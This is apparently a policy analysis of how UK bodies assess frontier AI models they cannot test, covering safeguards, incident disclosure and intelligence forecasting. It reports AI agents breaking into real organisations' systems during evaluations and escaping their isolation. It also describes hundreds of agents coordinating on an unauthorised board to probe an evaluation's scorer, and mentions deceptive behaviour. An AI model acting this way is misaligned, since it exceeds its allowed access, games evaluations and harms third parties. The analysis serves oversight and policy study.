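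Fable 5.1 is better evidence about safeguards, as long as officials are asking about those on the public version. Anthropic provides Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, but anyone who gets past Fable 5.1's safeguards gains some of the same abilities. For a department worried about criminals, the strength of those safeguards may be the more urgent question. AISI's staff could have tested them without Anthropic's permission to use Mythos 5.1. But they would have lacked the private information about classifiers that Anthropic had shared in the past, so failing to get past the safeguards would have been weaker evidence of their strength than before.

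Tests of Fable 5.1 could also show how the shared model behaves in everyday work. They would be much less useful for repeating the cyber test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, because the classifiers would probably redirect many of the requests to Opus 4.8.

### What AISI knew about Mythos 5

AISI had its own results for Mythos 5, obtained with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If that is right, Mythos 5.1 can do at least what AISI had seen Mythos 5 do. Officials would be combining AISI's measurements with Anthropic's claim, which is better than relying on the claim alone.

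The results on behaviour are harder to apply to Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the July tests, but AISI said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use, as Ticong notes. Investigators found no real-world harm.

The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, but this is not the rate for Mythos 5, because the runs included other models. Officials also can't get a rate by dividing the 17 actions by the 122 runs, because one run can contain several actions. To estimate a rate for Mythos 5, they would need to know how many runs used it and how many of those contained these actions. AISI's staff had the records to work this out, but readers of the press reports did not.

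Anthropic then compared the two models in a simulation. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. The company's separate review of AISI's records was unfinished in September.

Better behaviour can also make a fault harder to find. If, for example, a fault appears in 8.2% of runs, a test of ten runs will miss it about 43% of the time. The less often a model misbehaves, the more runs testers need to be confident that they have seen its worst behaviour, so a short test of Mythos 5.1 might have been falsely reassuring.

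### What AISI knew about GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. At the end of the month, AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

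OpenAI's new model therefore misbehaved more than four times as often as its older one on this measure, but in Anthropic's simulation Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. An official who had not tested a new model could not have assumed that it would behave like its predecessor, or predicted whether it would behave better or worse.

The rates for Astra and Mythos 5.1 are both close to 30%, but this does not show that the two models are equally risky, because AISI and Anthropic designed their simulations separately and may have counted different things as harmful. A fair comparison would run both models through the same simulation. AISI had a suitable simulation and needed only access to Mythos 5.1.

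Astra is still useful evidence for deciding on precautions. Together with the results for Mythos 5, it shows that leading models from two companies can attack targets nobody asked them to attack. It would have been prudent to assume that Mythos 5.1 might too, and to keep it away from sensitive systems until someone had checked.

The table sets out how far each source could help officials judge Mythos 5.1.

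| Source | Produced by | Capability | Safeguards | Behaviour | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anthropic, with some outside testers | Detailed minimum | Mostly tests of Fable 5.1 | Detailed, but similar checks missed earlier incidents | Anthropic chose most of the tests and what to publish |
| Fable 5.1 | Any customer who tests it | Minimum, with little on cyber attacks | Direct evidence for the public version only | Everyday tasks | An older model may have answered |
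| Tests of Mythos 5 | AISI | Minimum, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Out of date | Serious faults in permissive conditions | The new model may behave differently |
| Tests of GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Rough guide to the industry's level | No evidence | Similar faults at another company | A different developer trained it |

No row gives an upper bound on what Mythos 5.1 can do. Trend estimates do not either, because Mythos Preview had exceeded the trend in April.

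### What officials are known to have done

AISI is not publicly known to have tested either Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. By 25 November 2026, its blog had posts about Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but none devoted to either September model. AISI doesn't publish all its results, so it may have tested one or both without saying so.

AISI's access was restored in October, but this does not establish that it received Claude Mythos 5.1, because Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon. Even if AISI could again receive new models from Anthropic, the company might not have supplied one it had released six weeks earlier.

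Officials are known to have talked to Anthropic, negotiated with the US government and continued testing other companies' models. AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets and published its findings on 23 October. The government has not said whether anyone wrote an assessment of Mythos 5.1, what evidence they used, or how confident they were. The NCSC or GCHQ may have had private information from the US that changed what they could know about the model.

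Officials could have done useful work without access to Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI could have bought access to Fable 5.1, attacked its safeguards and measured how well it found flaws in source code, while checking which model had answered each request. Officials could also have asked Anthropic for the full records of its simulations, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

They could also have asked Anthropic to run AISI's own simulation on Mythos 5.1 in the US and send back the records. AISI could then have compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 without anyone outside the US having access to the newer model. But AISI would have had to show Anthropic a private test, which the company might later use in training, and trust it to run the test properly. AISI might have accepted these drawbacks because it could not otherwise examine the model.

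## What AI companies tell the government

Officials could at least read a system card for Mythos 5.1. When a company is still developing a model, or uses it only internally, there is usually no system card and no version on sale, so officials depend largely on what the developer tells them. AISI's directors warned in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

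Three incidents in the summer of 2026 give a rough test of how good this source is. In each, AI agents got into someone else's systems, and the dates indicate how quickly the company found out and told others.

### Three incidents and their delays

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, 37 days later.

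If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked a real company, OpenAI could have truthfully answered "not that we know of".

Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest events, depending on when in April they happened. In June, partway through that period, Anthropic gave Mythos 5's behaviour a reassuring rating.

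The slowest disclosure to a government was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials made it public on 23 September.

The table compares these cases with the incident in AISI's own cyber tests in July. Where only the month of an event is public, the table gives the delay as a range.

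| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Delay from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; technical report on 26 August | 3 to 5 days; 44 to 46 days for the report |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest events |
| Medicare portal | June | August, at the latest | Government on 10 September; public on 23 September | 72 to 101 days to the government; 85 to 114 to the public |
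| AISI's cyber test | July | 28 July | 4 August | 7 days from discovery |

A company has to notice an incident before it can report it, so each delay has two parts. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took roughly one to three months to learn of the break-in, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the affected government. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, while a duty to report would mainly shorten the second.

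Some delay is reasonable because investigators need time to establish whose agents were responsible, and announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it can invite more attacks. But the AI Security Institute contained its own incident within about an hour of discovery and published a technical report a week later. A company can also warn a victim privately long before it is ready to publish. A bill before Parliament would require British providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

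OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just after AISI finished testing it. By then, OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in but had not yet told the Australian government. If it had not told AISI either, the institute's staff tested Astra without knowing how one of the company's agents had recently behaved outside AISI's own tests.

Models also improve while a government waits to hear about an incident. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 40% to 60% in 72 to 101 days. By the time the government hears about the incident, the agent involved may no longer be the most capable one in use.

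These dates don't show what the British government knew. Companies may have told AISI or the NCSC in confidence before they told the public, and neither body would necessarily have said so.

### What outside reports added

On the day OpenAI published its technical report, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

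These details change how a security official would assess the incident. A handful of agents breaking out of a test might point to a fault in one configuration, but if more than half of 1,200 agents join in, the official has to ask whether the same model would behave this way whenever many copies of it can communicate. The agents' apparent motive, a wish to understand the scorer, also matters because guarding the answer keys more closely would not remove it.

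METR reached its own conclusions, but an outsider can't count agents or read their messages without the developer's records, which OpenAI could have refused to share. Outside investigation therefore depends on the company's cooperation, but it gives officials a second interpretation of the same evidence.

Officials could check the other two cases in different ways. AISI detected its own incident two days before Anthropic's announcement, so British officials had first-hand evidence about Mythos 5 and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. In the Medicare case, the Australian government could examine its own portal once it knew where to look, but it could not have examined OpenAI's records to see whether the agent had tried anything similar elsewhere.

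The public first learned of two of the three incidents from the victim rather than the AI company. Victims are a useful independent source, but they notice only attacks that leave traces, and they may not realise the attacker was an AI company's agent.

### What MPs asked

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers were running "sufficiently robust pre-deployment safety evaluations". She also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

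Onwurah described "several" agents escaping their limits, although METR's count of about 700 had been public for nine days. The MP was asking whether one public incident should change policy, but OpenAI already knew about a second, involving the Medicare portal, and could have told her about it. The Australian government had not heard about it either.

Onwurah's letter also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, including on AI. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains. Companies inform ministers through people as well as documents, and advice is harder to judge when it comes from someone who both holds a public post and represents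 a developer.

In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure. Narayan replied that "close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing", according to Parallel Parliament. He added that AISI's tests had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. He did not describe a reporting duty, a deadline or a regular channel.

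His answer is good evidence that companies act on faults AISI brings to them, but the question was about faults AISI has not found. A company that responds promptly to AISI's findings could still be slow to disclose faults it finds itself.

MPs raised the problem with OpenAI at a hearing on 13 October, and the company's representative could not assure them that all incidents had been made public. OpenAI may have known of others it was not ready to disclose, or it may only have been unable to rule out incidents it had not yet found. The second explanation is quite plausible after July and August, and if it is correct, the representative was right not to promise more. Either way, officials can't treat the public list as complete.

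### The Prime Minister's judgement of 30 November

The largest judgement that the government has drawn partly from company evidence is that AI might be approaching a point where its development needs little or no human involvement. Burnham gave this assessment on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons select committees. Researchers call such development recursive self-improvement, where an AI system builds a more capable one, which builds the next.

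Burnham said he had formed this view by talking to AISI and the heads of AI laboratories. 10 Downing Street says he spoke on Saturday 28 November to Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace, and what governments should do. Downing Street did not publish their answers. He had not yet spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

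Burnham also had a letter from AISI's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated the next day, 29 November. He read parts of it to the committee and asked the institute to publish it. In the passages quoted by LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the directors said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement.

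Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. They were more confident that safety techniques have "significant limitations", and said there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

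Burnham's phrase "dangerous tipping point" sounds more certain than the letter, though he did read out its caveats. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports the directors' warning that signs of self-improvement may become available only after it has begun. This gives Burnham a reason to act before the evidence is strong, since a government that waited for proof might get it too late to set rules. But the warning also makes the forecast hard to test, because a lack of visible signs would not count strongly against it.

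### The evidence behind AISI's letter

AISI drew on three years of its own research into models' capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Inc. Russia gives the main company figures:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision. The share in February was less than 1%.
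- More than 90% of Anthropic's research work involved AI substantially, but the company had not recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents doing nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, compared with about half a day's work at the start of the year.
- In September, the agents OpenAI's researchers used would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

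Only the companies could have produced these figures, which show striking increases but are hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. OpenAI's figures measure how much its staff use agents, and a twelvefold rise in agents' work does not mean twelve times as many useful results, because some of that work may repeat failed attempts or produce code that nobody needs. The cost comparison uses a price that OpenAI sets, which may be well above what it costs the company to run an agent.

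AISI's own tests do not have these problems. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building and securing the test, and a model solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, AISI had expected to use the test for several months and gave Burnham the findings before he spoke to the committee.

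Both models carried out original, experimental security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before. This is some indirect evidence about whether models could do AI research, which also involves much trying of things that may fail. The evidence is indirect because an attacker in a simulated network knows when it has succeeded, while an AI researcher often has to decide what an unclear result means. AISI's directors list weakness in judging unclear results among the things that could slow progress, along with shortages of computing power and new training data.

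The evidence AISI can check for itself is mostly about what finished models can do. The letter's central claim is about how companies make their next models, and for evidence on that AISI relies much more on company data. Inc. Russia notes that many of the statistics come from the developers' internal estimates.

METR has tried to check part of this claim from inside Anthropic, and in November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Across that interval, a year's progress at the old rate would take between about nine months and four. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained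 most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further one.

Outsiders can check whether progress has sped up by comparing scores on public benchmarks, but the cause is much harder for them to establish. More computing power or a good idea from a human researcher could produce the same scores, and in April Anthropic credited its human researchers for the jump it measured with Mythos Preview. METR's access makes its explanation more credible than a company statement, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted some material relevant to bottlenecks. He concludes that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, which he calls a naive extrapolation. That conclusion goes well beyond what the speed-up alone can support.

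### How far to trust the companies

The best reason to listen to the companies is that they have seen systems no official has. They have also volunteered damaging information. Anthropic announced its breaches itself, although the news could drive away customers and encourage regulation. Officials have good reason to believe a company that admits something against its own interests.

It is less clear whether warnings about self-improvement fall into that category. Amodei has called for slower development and legislation, which would restrict his own company. But a company that wants to raise money benefits if investors think its models will soon build their own successors. According to LBC, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote in September that the debate ranged from talk of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before a stock market flotation.

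Staff have different incentives from their employers. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, before his equity in the company had vested, according to NDTV. He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes it harder to dismiss the fear as a sales technique, but it does not show that the fear is correct or give officials any information about a particular model.

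Officials should give much less weight to a company's silence than to its admissions. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a company's agents have caused a serious incident. If they have, there is a probability q that the company would have found and reported it by now. If the company has reported nothing, the probability of an incident falls to:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If an official starts from even odds that an incident occurred (p = 0.5), and the company would have reported nine incidents in ten by now (q = 0.9), silence lowers the probability to 9%. If the company would have reported only half of them (q = 0.5), the probability falls only to 33%. These values of q are illustrative, but the delays in 2026 suggest that q is low in the first months after a test, which is when an official would be assessing a new model.

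Automating AI development could make companies' knowledge of their own models less reliable. AISI's directors warn that if AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems for some of the checking, and those systems' mistakes could carry over into later models. A company that shares everything it knows with the government could then still give it wrong information.

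Some kinds of company evidence are easier to check than others. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. A base model is one that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. A company can measure perplexity before it turns the base model into a product, when officials know least. But scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text and split it into tokens the same way, and officials cannot tell from a low score whether a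 model can break into a network. AISI would also need access to the model, or to its predictions, to confirm the figure.

AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and being open about automated research. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. Burnham has also asked the companies to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by AISI, and included openness about incidents in his proposals for the G20. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, doubts that requests will be enough. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he said laboratories were unlikely to let the world "see under the hood" voluntarily.

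In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow them in some form. Such evaluators could see a model months before AISI receives it and notice incidents the company has not announced. If they may report directly to AISI, British officials gain a separate source inside the company. If the company must approve each report, officials still rely on what it chooses to disclose.

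## Intelligence assessment: the NCSC and MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

Intelligence analysts can assess the danger from a new AI model without examining it, because they start with the people who might misuse it. They ask who wants to harm the UK and what has stopped them so far, then judge whether a more capable model would remove that obstacle.

### Starting from the attacker

In their April 2026 letter to businesses, ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the most serious cyber attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models could increasingly do work that used to need rare expertise. Lack of skill was the obstacle for most criminals, but hostile states already employ skilled hackers, so the same models mainly help states work faster and attack more targets.

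A simple formula shows why this difference matters. Suppose N groups want to carry out a certain attack, a share c of them have the skill to try it once, and a share v of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

N × c × v

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups want to break into hospital networks, 2% have the skill, and half of the attempts succeed, so the expected number of successful break-ins is 1. If a new model raises the skilled share to 10%, the expected number rises to 5, even though the groups' intentions have not changed. Analysts can estimate the number of groups (N) from what they know about hostile groups, and the success rate (v) partly from the state of the defences. How much a model raises the skilled share (c) depends on the model itself and is hard to estimate without testing it.

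*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the NCSC in May 2025, sorts attackers by ability. The NCSC judged that in the near term only highly capable states had the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Skilled criminals would try to get round the safeguards on existing models and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novice criminals and hackers for hire would gain some ability, from a low base. These judgements do not name specific models, so officials can apply them to a model that nobody in Britain has tested.

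### How analysts state uncertainty

UK analysts express probability in a fixed set of terms. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains the scale and sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which houses the post. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven bands:

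| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The scale also discourages them from writing that something "might" happen, which hints at a judgement without making one. Readers still need to know the scale, because a "realistic possibility" may sound like a slim chance but means a little less than even odds.

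Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating describes how sound the basis for the judgement is and how easily the judgement might change. It takes account of the information available, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. An analyst can therefore think an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Analysts should briefly state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

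This format would suit an untested model. In September 2026, for example, an analyst might have judged with moderate confidence that Mythos 5.1 was highly likely to be at least as good at cyber attacks as Mythos 5, because AISI had tested the older model and Anthropic had compared the two. The analyst should have had low confidence in any estimate of how likely Mythos 5.1 was to attack targets nobody had asked it to attack, because the main evidence was Anthropic's own simulation. The statement could have said that confidence would rise if AISI ran its simulation on the new model, which would have shown ministers how the loss of access had limited the assessment.

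The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) also require analysts to say which judgements rest on information and which rest only on assumptions that fill an information gap. Analysts should explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Each judgement should be testable, with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe.

### How the NCSC's 2025 judgements have fared

In May 2025, the NCSC said the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of 25% to 35% on the official scale. It published no confidence rating with this judgement. It also said that skilled attackers would need to stay involved, but did not use a probability term for that claim.

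Eleven months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network by itself in 3 of 10 attempts. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. Taken at face value, these two events showed that fully automated attacks had arrived.

The NCSC could reply that the simulated network had no active defenders, and that neither case involved a hostile group running an advanced operation without skilled people. This is hard to settle because the assessment does not define "advanced", and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

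Even if the judgement was a miss, one miss is weak evidence against the analysts, because events with a probability of 25% to 35% should happen about three times in ten. Someone would have to check many judgements together to find out whether the NCSC uses its probability terms accurately. The table lists five from the same assessment.

| Judgement, May 2025 | Stated probability | Evidence by late 2026 |
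|---|---|---|
| Outside the most capable states, most groups will use or adapt existing models | Almost certain | Consistent with what is known |
| AI will improve existing methods of attack, not create new kinds | Highly likely | Consistent, according to the NCSC |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Consistent: developers restrict their strongest cyber models |
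| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not keep up | Realistic possibility | Hard to check without a measure of vulnerability |
| Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Probably happened in tests; unclear for hostile groups |

The NCSC assessed attackers better than technology. The judgement that looks most doubtful depended on how fast models would improve, a question on which analysts who start from the attacker have the least evidence. The assessment sensibly said that technical surprise was likely, but it did not say what would count as a surprise, so that claim would be hard to prove wrong.

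A good overall record would also mean less than it seems to, because five of the seven probability terms in the assessment's key judgements are "almost certainly". One of those judgements is that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is close to a truism. Under PHIA's standards, analysts should avoid truisms.

Some of the NCSC's public statements have been harder to reconcile with each other. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, called models like Mythos a warning shot but said AI was not yet a national security threat. He reasoned that the models exposed more vulnerabilities but did not find new kinds of attack, Clarke reports in *Claude Mythos a "warning shot" about AI risks, says top cybersecurity chief*. This reasoning agreed with the 2025 assessment but does not support his conclusion, because an attacker who quickly finds an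 old weakness in a power station can do as much damage as one who invents a new method. By November Horne was giving the same reason for a much graver warning.

### The Five Eyes statement and the July letter

On 22 June 2026, ten days after the US government suspended foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning. They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

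In the passages of the statement that Computer Weekly quotes, the agencies name no model, test result or incident, and they use none of the terms on the UK's probability scale. They assert that adversaries already use AI to move faster, but do not say whether this is based on intelligence reports, company data or AISI's tests.

It is also unclear what would happen within months. The agencies said that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in that time. AISI's figures support this, because if models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an estimate of it will be half the true value within five months. The claim that cyber security itself will be transformed within months is much stronger, and the agencies gave no date or measure for checking it.

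There are reasons for such vagueness. The agencies were addressing company boards, and publishing their evidence could have exposed sources. They were more specific about what to do:

- connect fewer systems to the internet and isolate those that do not need to be exposed;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates;
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly;
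- rehearse the response to a breach.

The agencies also urged companies to use AI to defend themselves, which was harder for British companies that had just lost access to two of the strongest models.

The chair of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, wrote to the NCSC on 25 June asking for more information about frontier models (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026), and the committee published both letters on 2 September.

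By then the letter was out of date. It came before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, before AISI disclosed the incident in its own tests, and before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

The NCSC responded to the incidents separately in August. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that some models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

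### The November warning

On 3 November the NCSC published its annual report, *State of the Cyber Nation*. The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would be used in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Critical national infrastructure includes energy, transport, health care, food and finance.

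"Highly likely" means 80% to 90%, but much of the coverage was less precise. The title of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), says the UK is "facing" such attacks within two years and gives no probability. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* sounds equally certain. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* calls repeated attacks "likely", which is a lower probability band but for a larger event. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2028" could mean 14 months from the warning or almost 26.

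In a lecture at RUSI in June, Horne had forecast that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "Likely" means 55% to 75%. The higher probability in the November forecast doesn't necessarily mean the NCSC had become more worried, because the two forecasts are about different events. A single ransomware attack could fulfil the November forecast, while the June forecast requires attacks across many systems and so should have a lower probability.

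The number of attacks on infrastructure helps explain why the NCSC could be so confident. It managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reports, or 40 a month. At that rate there would be about 560 between November 2026 and the start of 2028. If each one has an independent probability r of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the probability of at least one such attack is:

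1 − (1 − r)^560

This reaches 80% when r is about 0.29%, or one incident in 350, and 90% when r is about 0.41%, or one in 240. Real incidents are not independent and the monthly rate will change, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that an analyst can make such a forecast confidently without access to any new model. Either a minor infection or a national blackout might fulfil the forecast, so it reveals little about severity.

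Intelligence on particular states is more useful for setting priorities. Horne said it is highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, and that China is best placed to do so, The Straits Times reports. The NCSC has also seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro. If Russian groups depend on open models, a closed American model may matter to them mainly as a preview of what they can download some months later.

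Horne's main argument was that British organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. The NCSC pointed to attacks in October on French supermarkets, where hackers changed the refrigeration controls and heated some units above 50°C. Eastern Eye presents these as an example of what hacking connected equipment can do, and does not describe them as AI-powered. They are better evidence for Horne's point about neglected technology than for a forecast about AI.

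### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. MI5 had launched the centre at its London headquarters earlier that year, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. The centre combines expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime. It uses all available secret and public sources to produce assessments that McCallum said would "separate the bluster from the realities" (Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026)).

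AITAC is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that McCallum wanted to prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments. The centre will help rank the threats, but the government will decide how to respond. The agency heads also briefed Cabinet in October.

Conflicting messages had been a problem. In April, ministers told businesses that the threat to them was changing, while the head of the NCSC said AI was not yet a national security threat. A single assessment would have given both the same basis for their statements.

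But agencies sometimes disagree for good reasons, and a shared text can hide the disagreement. If AISI's tests suggested that a model was dangerous while the National Crime Agency saw no criminals interested in it, ministers would need to hear both findings. PHIA's standards require analysts to tell readers about significant differences they cannot resolve. AITAC will be more useful if it reports these differences than if it looks for wording everyone can accept.

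McCallum said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI added "a new twist". He gave the most weight to biological weapons, although he said this risk had not yet materialised. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports him saying that many terrorists have long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have found them hard to obtain. He said AI might give people with little expertise the knowledge they lack, and he saw a separate risk that it could generate new pathogens.

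McCallum's reasoning follows the pattern of threat-led assessment: terrorists have the intent but lack the knowledge, and AI might provide it. But his assessment of the danger from less sophisticated groups depends on whether models' guardrails work, which intelligence about terrorists cannot establish. If AISI cannot test the next model, AITAC will have to guess whether that model's guardrails work. McCallum also gave no probability, and it is unclear whether his "greatest weight" reflected how likely a biological attack is or how many people it could kill.

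McCallum was also worried about speed. MI5 has specialist units that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years, and they are finding that AI is shortening that timeframe, according to Elbalad News, an Arabic-language site relaying Politico. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, published within a few months of each other, show why long plans are difficult. If the doubling time stayed at 8 months for five years, models could complete tasks about 180 times as long as today's. At 4.7 months, they could complete tasks about 7,000 times as long. Neither result is a literal forecast, but the difference between them means that a five-year plan that depends on knowing the rate is of little use.

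### Where intelligence is weakest

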